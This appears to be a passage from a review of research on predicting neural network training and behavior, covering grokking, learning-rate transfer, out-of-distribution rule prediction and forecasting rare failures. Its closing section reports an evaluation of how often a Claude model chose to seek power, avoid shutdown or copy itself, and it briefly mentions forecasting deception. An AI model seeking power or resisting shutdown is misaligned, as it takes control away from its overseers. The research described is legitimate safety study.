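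An invented example with four items illustrates the modes. A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The strengths of the four modes are in the ratio $\sqrt7:\sqrt3:1:1$. The strongest covers what all four items share, the next separates animals from plants, and the last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The network also makes temporary mistakes. Its output for "a salmon can fly" is about 1/4 once it has learned the first mode, rises toward 1/2 as it learns the second, and falls to zero only when it learns to tell the animals apart. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to false beliefs that children hold temporarily.

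Psychologists already knew that children learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and simulations of nonlinear networks had produced the same order, so these are retrodictions. The formula itself does more, because it gives the whole learning curve from the data and the initial weights, and simulated linear networks follow it closely. (Models like word2vec learn the eigenmodes of word counts in the same way, largest first.)

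The small start is essential. According to Simon and colleagues, when the initial weights or the network's output scale are large, the network fits the data through many tiny changes to its weights and barely alters its internal representations. Theorists call this lazy learning. A lazy network's test error is often predictable from the architecture and the data, but the network learns no new features for the theory to predict. Some recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy learning.

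### A race between two solutions

A linear network can't learn XOR, the rule that exactly one of two statements is true. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of linear networks to ReLU networks by treating them as sets of linear pathways, each active only on certain inputs. The pathways that learn fastest determine what the network does.

In their simplest test, four examples sit at the corners of a square, $(\pm1,\pm1)$, with each class occupying two opposite corners. A third coordinate is $\Delta$ for one class and $-\Delta$ for the other, so a linear rule can separate the classes whenever $\Delta$ is above zero. The network could use one pathway for each class, which gives the linear rule, or one for each example, which gives the XOR rule. A pathway's strength $s$ is the length of the average of input times label, counting only the examples on which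 it is active. With one pathway per class, opposite corners cancel and leave $\Delta/2$. With one per example, the strength is $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. These are equal when

$$\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}\approx 0.82$$

Below this value, the XOR pathways learn faster, so the theory predicts that a ReLU network will learn a nonlinear boundary well before the problem requires one. In simulations, a network with 128 hidden units closely followed the faster of the two calculated curves. The prediction is definite and somewhat surprising, but it is for a dataset of only four points.

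### When concept directions line up

The linear representation hypothesis assumes that a concept has roughly the same direction in every context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how this agreement develops during training. They use two yes-or-no concepts, shape and color. Let $q$ be $+1$ for a square and $-1$ for a circle, and let $c$ be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. Apart from a constant, the average activations for each kind of object are

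$$h = q\,g_1 + c\,g_2 + qc\,g_3$$

The vector $g_3$ is an interaction, an effect of shape that depends on color. Going from circle to square changes the activations by $2(g_1+g_3)$ for red objects and $2(g_1-g_3)$ for blue ones. If $g_1$ and $g_3$ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of these two directions is

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu = \frac{\|g_3\|^2}{\|g_1\|^2}$$

The training data have one such ratio for the inputs, $\nu_x$, and another for the target outputs, $\nu_y$. Yang and colleagues prove that training a two-layer linear network ends with $\nu = \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$. For example, if the ratios are 0.5 and 0.02, $\nu$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.82. If either ratio is zero, the directions agree perfectly, as earlier theorists had proved for standard classification.

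The agreement can also be better in the middle of training than at the end. When the data favor shape over the interaction, $g_1$ grows first and $\alpha$ approaches 1, then drops as $g_3$ catches up. Smaller initial weights make the peak higher and longer. A linear readout that learns to recognize squares from red objects alone makes fewer mistakes on blue objects when $\alpha$ is higher.

The team tested three of the theory's predictions on small image classifiers, and all three held. Agreement peaked higher with smaller initial weights, ended higher in deeper networks, and increased from layer to layer. However, the theory predicts that agreement changes steadily in one direction through the layers, so it doesn't explain why linear features are often clearest in a language model's middle layers.

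Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, common nonlinear functions can't improve the agreement and usually weaken it. Removing one should therefore make concept directions more consistent. They tested this prediction in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, by removing the nonlinear function from the block just before the activations they measured. They used 18 concepts, each a translation between two languages, with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". As predicted, agreement rose for all 18. Readouts generalized at least as well as before for 17 of them, but average accuracy improved by only about one percentage point.

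### Taking grokking apart

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered it in small transformers learning operations such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks soon answered every training question correctly but failed on new ones. Much later, their accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100%. Grokking is a good test for theories of training because training accuracy, which is already perfect and stays so, gives no sign that the jump is coming.

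Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and grokked after roughly 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer $c$ by a sum of waves:

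$$\sum_k \beta_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each wave is highest at the correct answer, but one wave isn't enough to identify it. With $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one. With $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which together single out the right answer. Removing any one of the five waves made its performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

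After finding this circuit, Nanda and colleagues examined earlier stages of training. Their measures included the loss when they kept only the five waves and the loss on the training data when they removed them. The network memorized the training data in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until about epoch 9,400, it gradually built the wave circuit, while its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy on new questions jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorized solution.

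Grokking was therefore much more gradual inside the network than it appeared from outside. But calculating the measures requires knowing which waves the finished network uses, and these vary with the random initialization. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come. In this report's terms, their account of the circuit is descriptive and their account of the phases is a retrodiction, though their work gave theorists something precise to explain.

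### How much data does a network need to grok?

Power's team had already seen that grokking takes longer with less data and doesn't happen at all below some amount. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, calculated this threshold for a toy network. It gives each number $i$ a vector $E_i$, adds the two vectors for a question, and passes the sum to a decoder. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training data, the decoder has to give the same answer to both, which pushes the vectors toward

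$$E_6+E_8 = E_5+E_9$$

With enough equations of this kind, the numbers must be evenly spaced on a line, and the network can then answer questions it has never seen. Ten numbers on a line have ten unknown positions, but shifting or stretching the whole line makes no difference, so the data must supply eight independent equations.

Liu and colleagues calculated how likely a random training set is to determine the right structure. The probability rises steeply when the set contains about 40% of all 55 sums, and networks trained on different fractions began to learn that structure at about the same fraction. The theory also correctly predicted that learning would speed up with more data, but its predicted number of steps was wrong. Researchers already knew that a threshold existed, but its value here came from the calculation and was not fitted to the networks. The calculation assumes that the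 networks add the two vectors, so it doesn't apply directly to transformers.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggested another explanation, which applies to more tasks. They assume that a network can fit its training data with either a memorizing or a generalizing circuit. Both can produce confident answers, and the more efficient circuit is the one that does so with smaller weights. Grokking happens if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network first memorizes, then gradually switches to the generalizing circuit because this reduces its weight penalty. In a simulation with two ready-made solutions, grokking disappeared when the team made them equally fast to learn, and the network never generalized when the memorizing solution was more efficient.

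A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows because it has to store every additional example, while a generalizing circuit already handles new examples without larger weights. So at some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. The team therefore predicted that if a network has already grokked, and training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorizing. They called this "ungrokking", and as far as they knew, nobody had tested for it before.

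Researchers already knew that networks often forget old abilities when they train on new data. The theory makes three predictions that distinguish ungrokking from this kind of forgetting. Ungrokking should happen even if the developer only removes examples and adds none. Accuracy should collapse abruptly at a particular dataset size instead of declining gradually. The strength of weight decay should not affect the final accuracy, because doubling it doubles the penalty on both circuits, and the same circuit still has the smaller penalty.

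The experiments confirmed these predictions. One-layer transformers had reached 100% accuracy on modular addition, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when the subset became small enough, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Other tasks gave similar results. The team also measured the efficiencies separately, using networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, and networks that relied almost entirely on the generalizing circuit. Only the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the data increased.

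Their other new phenomenon, "semi-grokking", is a late rise to only moderate accuracy. Under the theory, it might occur near the critical size, where neither circuit has a clear advantage, but training could also settle on one circuit. The team trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, with one reaching 83% accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because semi-grokking was rare and because its absence wouldn't have counted against the theory.

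Ungrokking is among the best examples of a theory of training predicting new behavior. The prediction was specific and went beyond ordinary forgetting. The team published it together with the results, so nobody else can check that the prediction came first, but ungrokking wasn't a known phenomenon that the theory could have been made to fit. The theory doesn't give the critical dataset size, which the team had to estimate from experiments, or explain why grokking time grows so quickly as the dataset shrinks.

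### How long is the delay, and which models have one?

Varma's account also depends on weight decay, although some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits in those networks. More recent work has studied simpler models, in which theorists can calculate the delay before generalization.

Linear regression with more weights than examples shows how a model can fit its training data long before it predicts new examples well. Some combinations of weights affect predictions on new examples but not on the training examples. Fitting the training data leaves these combinations at their random starting values, and only weight decay shrinks them, in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its strength. If $\lambda = 0.01$, shrinking them to 1% of their initial size takes $\ln(100)/0.01\approx 460$ units of time, while the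 model may have fitted the training data after 5 units. If the correct solution doesn't use those combinations, accuracy on new examples will improve long after training accuracy has stopped changing, and halving the weight decay will double the delay.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs in this type of regression and bounds the delay in terms of the training settings. Its experiments suggest that the bounds also describe grokking in nonlinear networks. A developer could then lengthen or eliminate the delay by changing the settings. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the delay for training with an explicit penalty on the weights. For networks without weight decay, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a solvable model in which the delay depends on the initial weights, the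 strength of the signal and the number of examples per dimension. It also warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. The regression example, for instance, groks without anything resembling two competing circuits.

The size of the model matters too. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on modular division and found that many could have memorized the data but generalized immediately. They suggest that a network groks only if memorizing is faster. To test this, they measured how long each model took to memorize random labels containing the same amount of information. The time depended almost entirely on the fraction $f$ of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

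$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12.1\,e^{11.1f}\ \text{epochs}$$

Memorizing takes about 37 epochs when the data fill a tenth of the model's capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. Larger models therefore memorize the same data faster. Consistent grokking began near the model size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing, although the predicted size was systematically off.

In each version of the task, the numbers wrap around at a chosen prime, and a larger prime means a larger dataset. Song and Ye fitted curves to both times for primes up to 139. When extended to larger primes, these curves no longer cross above about 168, which implies that no model of any size should grok consistently there. At 197 and 199, none of the model sizes they tried grokked in all ten runs. Like forecasts from scaling laws, this one extrapolates fitted curves. Song and Ye offer theoretical reasons for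 the shape of the curves but describe the memorization formula as an empirical fit. Their method is therefore largely descriptive, although it was guided by a hypothesis about why training has the outcome it does.

### Choosing the learning rate for a large model

Developers of large models use a theory of training to choose the learning rate. Training wastes computing power if the rate is too low and can fail if it's too high. For one weight $w$ with loss $\frac12hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$. The steps grow when $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the limit on the curvature is 200.

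Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that when networks train on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stays there. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have since worked out how the oscillations at this limit push the network toward flatter regions of the loss, and can now closely predict the path of its weights. They still can't explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic nonlinear networks.

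The best learning rate usually changes with the size of the model, and trying many rates on a very large model would take too much compute. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, avoids this by specifying how the initial weights and the learning rate should change with width, the number of units in each layer. Each unit in a layer of width $n$ adds up $n$ terms. With random initial weights, these terms partly cancel, so their sum grows like $\sqrt n$. The changes made by training all push the sum in the same direction, so their combined effect grows like $n$. With the Adam optimizer, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the rate for hidden layers must fall in proportion to $1/n$ to keep the effect of a step the same at every width. For example, a rate of 0.008 at width 256 becomes 0.0005 at width 4,096.

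The theory also determines how to scale the output layer. Simon and colleagues explain that as the width grows, every scaling that keeps training stable and useful leads either to a lazy limit, where the features stay frozen, or to a limit where they continue to change, which μP produces. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues used μP to tune a model with 40 million parameters and applied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training it.

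This is a forecast about models that don't exist yet, and developers save a lot of money when it's right. The theory doesn't fully explain why the forecast works so well, because it describes what happens as width approaches infinity and doesn't predict how quickly the best learning rate settles. Tuning a small model would be useless if the rate settled only at enormous widths, but in practice it settles early. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few network properties that largely determine the best rate stabilize quickly as width increases, but this only partly explains the pattern. Theorists understand increasing depth less well than increasing width, because depth has more than one reasonable limit and they don't yet know which matters more.

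μP predicts that a setting found on a small model will carry over to a large one, but developers still have to find that setting by trial and error. Even with a complete theory, μP would not predict the large model's abilities.

### Singular learning theory

Developmental interpretability aims to divide training into stages and explain what a network learns in each one. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory measures the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's own. For small $\varepsilon$, this volume is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient.

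A single weight with loss $w^2$ can be up to 0.01 from zero before the loss exceeds 0.0001, while one with loss $w^4$ can be up to 0.1 from zero. Their learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, so the lower coefficient corresponds to a wider range of weights with low loss. A solution with a lower coefficient can therefore have less precise weights, which makes it simpler in a useful sense, even if it has just as many weights.

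In Bayesian statistics, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits, the preferred solution after $n$ examples is the one with the lowest value of

$$n L + \lambda\ln n$$

where $L$ is its average loss. With few examples, a simple solution can win despite a higher loss. With many, the more accurate one wins. If the more accurate solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 5, the preference switches at about 4,200 examples. The theory calls such a switch a phase transition, and developmental interpretability looks for similar ones during training.

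In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient around a small two-layer language model's current weights at checkpoints during training. Flat points in the resulting curve separated several stages. The model first learned which words often follow each other, then learned longer phrases, and then built the induction circuit. This is a promising way to find out when something changes inside a network, because it requires no knowledge of the network's circuits, whereas Nanda's measures need a finished circuit to compare with. But the team located the stages after training was over.

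Such measurements are hard to turn into forecasts because the theory concerns a Bayesian learner that considers all possible weights, while gradient descent follows a single path and can get stuck. The formula gives the number of examples at which the preference switches, not the training step. Forecasting with it would also require knowing the loss and the coefficient of a solution that the network hasn't found yet. In their April 2026 review of the field, Simon and colleagues welcomed the approach as another attempt at a predictive theory of learning. They described its goals and tools but didn't credit it with a successful forecast about a language model.

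### From modular arithmetic to language models

Most precise results in this area concern networks or tasks much simpler than real ones. The formula for step-by-step learning requires a linear network, whitened inputs and weights that start out aligned with the data. Modular addition has one rule, which a network either finds or doesn't. Varma and colleagues point out that learning to write requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, with circuits that differ widely in speed and efficiency. Their explanation of the sudden jump in grokking assumes that nothing lies between the memorizing circuit and the generalizing one. If there are many circuits in between, the jump may not occur.

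Some of the ideas may still carry over. Other researchers had found that the ability to learn from context, which depends on induction circuits, later fades in networks trained without weight decay but remains strong in those trained with it. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency also explains this, since an induction circuit works on new text and doesn't have to store it. They proposed this explanation after the result was known, and didn't test it.

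The theories are also nearly silent about meaning. In a linear network, the strength of a mode determines when the network learns it, whether the mode separates animals from plants or honest answers from dishonest ones. To forecast when a language model will learn to deceive, one would first have to identify the corresponding pattern in its training data, and the theory doesn't say how. Simon and colleagues expect their proposed mechanics of learning to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and hope to combine it with mechanistic interpretability. (One of the few theorems about training that does bear on conduct concerns subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data.)

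## Can a network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs be predicted in advance?

Users will give a model far more inputs than its developers can test, and some will be unlike anything in the tests. Researchers have tried to predict where a trained model will go wrong by studying its internals, its training task, or the statistics of its earlier outputs.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Two models can agree on every familiar input and still disagree on new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation by training 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. A model could learn to count, accepting any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, or to check nesting, which also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left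 to right.

The string `(())` passes both tests, and `(()(` fails both. The string `())(` passes the counting test but fails the nesting test, because its first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The training data contained only strings on which the two rules agree, so either rule would give a perfect score. The team then used strings like `())(` to find out which rule each model had learned.

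All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On unfamiliar ones, some accepted nearly everything, as the counting rule would, and others rejected most strings, as the nesting rule would. Eighteen others classified strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. This shortcut often fails on familiar strings, so the models can't have relied on it there. The team suspects it was left over from early training.

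To predict which rule each model would use on unfamiliar strings, the team looked at its attention heads while it processed familiar ones. They called a position a violation if the closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones there. In some heads, the amount of attention cleanly separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the relevant strings. A model with such a head seemed to be tracking nesting, so the team expected it to use the nesting rule.

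Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. The method found 68% of the models that did. The 96% is partly due to two-layer models tending toward nesting anyway. A fairer measure is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5. On held-out models, the head method scored 0.85, but a baseline that used only the training settings scored 0.95, because depth and weight decay largely determined which rule a model learned.

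The internals were more useful on combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictors had not been fitted to, where the baseline fell to 0.54 and the head method scored 0.73. A developer would therefore need the internals when trying new settings, but could ignore them after training many models with the same settings. Interpreting the heads made the prediction easier to understand, but a classifier using five general statistics about attention, such as the largest attention weight, scored slightly higher than the head method in both tests (0.88 and 0.75).

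The team also studied 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but a different one for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The presence of a head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted that a model would follow the main-clause rule on unfamiliar ones, with 76% precision and 85% recall. These figures imply that about 67% of the models followed that rule and that the head method classified about 72% of them correctly, a small improvement over always guessing the more common rule.

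### Heads that predict a rule without supporting it

To test whether the bracket models needed these heads, Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Some of the heads always attended more to violations, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after this ablation, as expected. Other heads, the "sign-matching" heads, attended to violations only when the string ended on one, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions. These heads predicted whether a model would follow the nesting rule about as well as the first kind did, but models with them followed the rule more closely after the ablation.

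This reversal appears when the team groups the heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings, where a quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to attending to violations. Someone predicting in advance would know only how the heads behave on familiar strings. When the team grouped them that way, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. In the question-forming models, ablation changed the results by less than one percentage point. The team calls the reversal "a proof of existence", not a general result.

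The effects of ablation on familiar strings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the effects on unfamiliar strings, which is a broader problem for research on circuits. Flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were often large. Someone who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. The models may have had backup components that worked only on familiar data.

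This work largely counts as prediction in advance, since the predictors didn't use the tested models' behavior on unfamiliar strings. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) rate attention-based interpretation as neither falsifiable, reproducible nor predictive. The bracket models are at least a partial counterexample on prediction. But the method needed a large population of similar models, and neither task has much to do with safety.

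### Checking whether the usual computation took place

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which of a large language model's answers would be correct. They worked mainly with one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used five tasks for which researchers already knew at least part of the model's mechanism.

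In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. It checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, then combines the results. To find where the activations encode one of these results, researchers copy part of the activations from one prompt into another. If it is the right part, the answer changes as though that result had changed.

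The team's main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same kind of copying to check a new prompt. Suppose the model has seen the task with dollars, and the new prompt uses lira. The team copies the intermediate result from the lira prompt into $k$ dollar prompts that the model answers correctly. The score is the fraction of these prompts that then give the answer the copied result implies:

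$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of matching answers}}{k}$$

Eight matches out of ten would give a score of 0.8. A high score suggests that the model processed the lira prompt in its usual way, so its answer is probably correct. Value probing, a method that takes less compute, trains a linear classifier to read the intermediate result from the activations. If the classifier has low confidence on a new prompt, the method predicts an error.

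The team compared these methods with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with classifiers trained on activations chosen without regard to their causal role. On familiar price questions, a classifier that used the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency changed, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.627 and the simulation's to 0.856. The team tried ten such changes, including typos, new wording and other languages. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of them, while value probing was less consistent.

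The model's confidence was sometimes a better predictor than simulation. This was true when prompts for an instruction-following task became longer (0.931 versus 0.860) and, by a slight margin, on the original questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The team attributes the MMLU result to researchers knowing only a small part of the mechanism, because the exam's subjects range from law to algebra and have little in common besides the format.

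These are strong baselines, and detecting wrong answers is useful for safety. However, the simulation runs after the model has answered the new prompt, so it predicts whether an existing answer is correct. Li and colleagues, by contrast, predicted a model's rule before showing it any unfamiliar strings. The tests also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so they don't show how many false alarms the method would raise in a model that is usually right.

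### Why a cause can be a better guide, or a worse one

One study found that a non-causal pattern can predict behavior, and the other found that causal features predict it best. Both can be true. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because low pressure produces both. But a barometer also falls when someone carries it up a mountain in fine weather, so its fall there is no longer a reliable sign of a storm.

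Li and colleagues measured attention only on strings like those in training, and compared models trained in much the same way. In that setting, a pattern that tends to develop along with the nesting rule is informative even if the model doesn't use it. Huang and colleagues took their measurements on the unfamiliar prompts, where many patterns that had accompanied correct answers no longer did. Features that the model used to reach its answer were more likely to remain informative.

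But an activation's causal role isn't enough to make it a good predictor. Huang's team found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but did not predict well whether it was correct. This is probably because the model computes these early results easily, even when it makes a mistake later.

### An illusion built from a circuit

Understanding a circuit can also help researchers choose an input that will cause an error. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the usual line length, and determine whether the next word will fit. Several attention heads contribute by attending to the last line break.

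The team found that these heads sometimes attended to the characters @@ instead in other kinds of text. In files that record changes to computer code, @@ marks a place where a new count might begin. When the team inserted @@ into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79.

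To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, the team tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and it usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly symbols from computer code, and they tended to divert the attention of the same heads. These trials are a good baseline, and the team used the circuit to find an error that ordinary testing would probably have missed. But the team had already seen the heads attend to @@ elsewhere, so the prediction went only a little beyond what they had observed. It also concerns a harmless error in one well-understood task.

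### Errors deduced from the training task

One can also predict a model's errors without looking inside it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that language models learn to predict the next word of internet text. They reasoned that such a model should do better when the task is common in that text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. The probability of the input should matter too, but less. This is a mechanistic theory, though its derivation is informal and gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

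The argument about likely answers uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

When someone decodes a message, only one output fits the input, so how common each output is shouldn't matter. But a neural network estimates the fit imperfectly and gives some weight to wrong outputs. Suppose it gives the correct sentence a fit of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1. If the wrong sentence is ten times as common, it scores higher when fit is multiplied by frequency, by a ratio of 1 to 0.6. McCoy's team doesn't assume that the network carries out this calculation, only that good next-word prediction produces similar behavior.

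"Embers of Autoregression" tested its predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using eleven tasks. One was a cipher that replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common in online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 often appear in explanations of ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Someone judging by difficulty would have expected similar results for all three. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% when the answer was an ordinary sentence to 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

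The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 converted Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, correctly 33% of the time. When the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31, it was never right. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. The team estimated that alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse order in internet text. For sorting numbers, ascending and descending order are similarly common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%. This comparison is especially useful because it shows that the theory also correctly predicts the absence of a large gap.

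The theory did not fit every result. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the text the team examined, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Input probability had a weaker effect, as predicted, but in some tests it had no effect on GPT-3.5. The team also chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle, and published the predictions together with the results. Even so, the theory succeeded on many tasks without being fitted to either model, and it predicted failures that a test designed for people would miss. It is only indirectly relevant to safety because it predicts when a model is likely to be wrong, but not when it will behave badly.

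### Do reasoning models still make these errors?

Newer models also learn by reinforcement, which rewards correct answers, and they write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) found that probability still influenced cipher decoding when models worked step by step, but they also found signs of genuine reasoning. Later that year, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their original tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1.

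o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely ones. It also used more tokens before responding when the answer was unlikely. How common the task was now mattered much less. For example, GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 3% accuracy, and o1 did so with 99.9%. The gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the team made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i".

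This test used a model that didn't exist when the team published its theory, so it is closer to a forecast than the 2023 experiments were. But the theory didn't clearly predict the outcome. The team thought that training for reasoning might remove the effects, while the remaining next-word training might preserve them. Large improvements don't refute the original claim, which was only that some tasks are harder for a model than others. But they make the claim harder to test, because a model that gets everything right shows no difference in accuracy between tasks.

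*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026) suggests how to extend the theory to both stages of training, next-word prediction and reinforcement learning. It describes models that bet on whether a key or a hammer will work when the key has just failed and the rule for which tool works may have changed. If the rule changes 5% of the time, Bayes' theorem gives the hammer a 21% chance of working after one failure and 57% after two. Before reinforcement learning, the models' bets on the hammer matched these chances almost exactly, at 22% and 56%. Afterwards, they placed 10% of their bets on it after one failure and 77% after two. Next-word prediction had taught them to match the probabilities, and rewards then pushed them toward the option more likely to win.

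The o1 experiment appears to be the latest direct retest, and o1 is now far behind the best models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Testing such models on simple ciphers and word lists no longer reveals much about which tasks are difficult for them. The general prediction, that unlikely answers take more effort and cause more errors, may still hold on much harder problems.

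### Forecasting rare failures from the worst cases so far

A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still misbehave when it handles millions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts such failures without any theory of the model's internals or training. It starts from the premise that most queries would produce some bad responses and some acceptable ones if the model answered them many times. The fraction of bad responses is more informative than a single pass or fail.

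Small probabilities add up across queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is $1-(1-0.0001)^{10000}$, or about 63%. In practice, a few queries are often much riskier than the others, so the team forecast how the risk of the worst query grows as the number of queries increases. Let $p_n$ be the level of risk that about one query in $n$ exceeds. The scaling rule is

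$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-\kappa}$$

where $C$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in a small test. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 32,000. On a base-10 scale, $-\log p_n$ has fallen from 6 to 4.5, or to three quarters of its earlier value. Two further steps of the same kind bring it to about 2.5, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a chance of about 1 in 340.

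The team first tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. This is a loose standard, since a forecast of 5% would pass even if the true probability were 50%. Across all the query counts they tried, including only 100, 72% of forecasts met this standard.

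The baseline fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of concentrating on the riskiest ones. It underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. The difference was greater in forecasts of how often queries would pass a danger level, when such queries were too rare to estimate their frequency directly from the test. Those forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven with the new method and by a factor of thousands with the baseline.

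The team also used 100,000 sets of instructions to test how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions. The team's forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The errors were 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline when no set of instructions in the small test had made the choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The team warns that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended situations.

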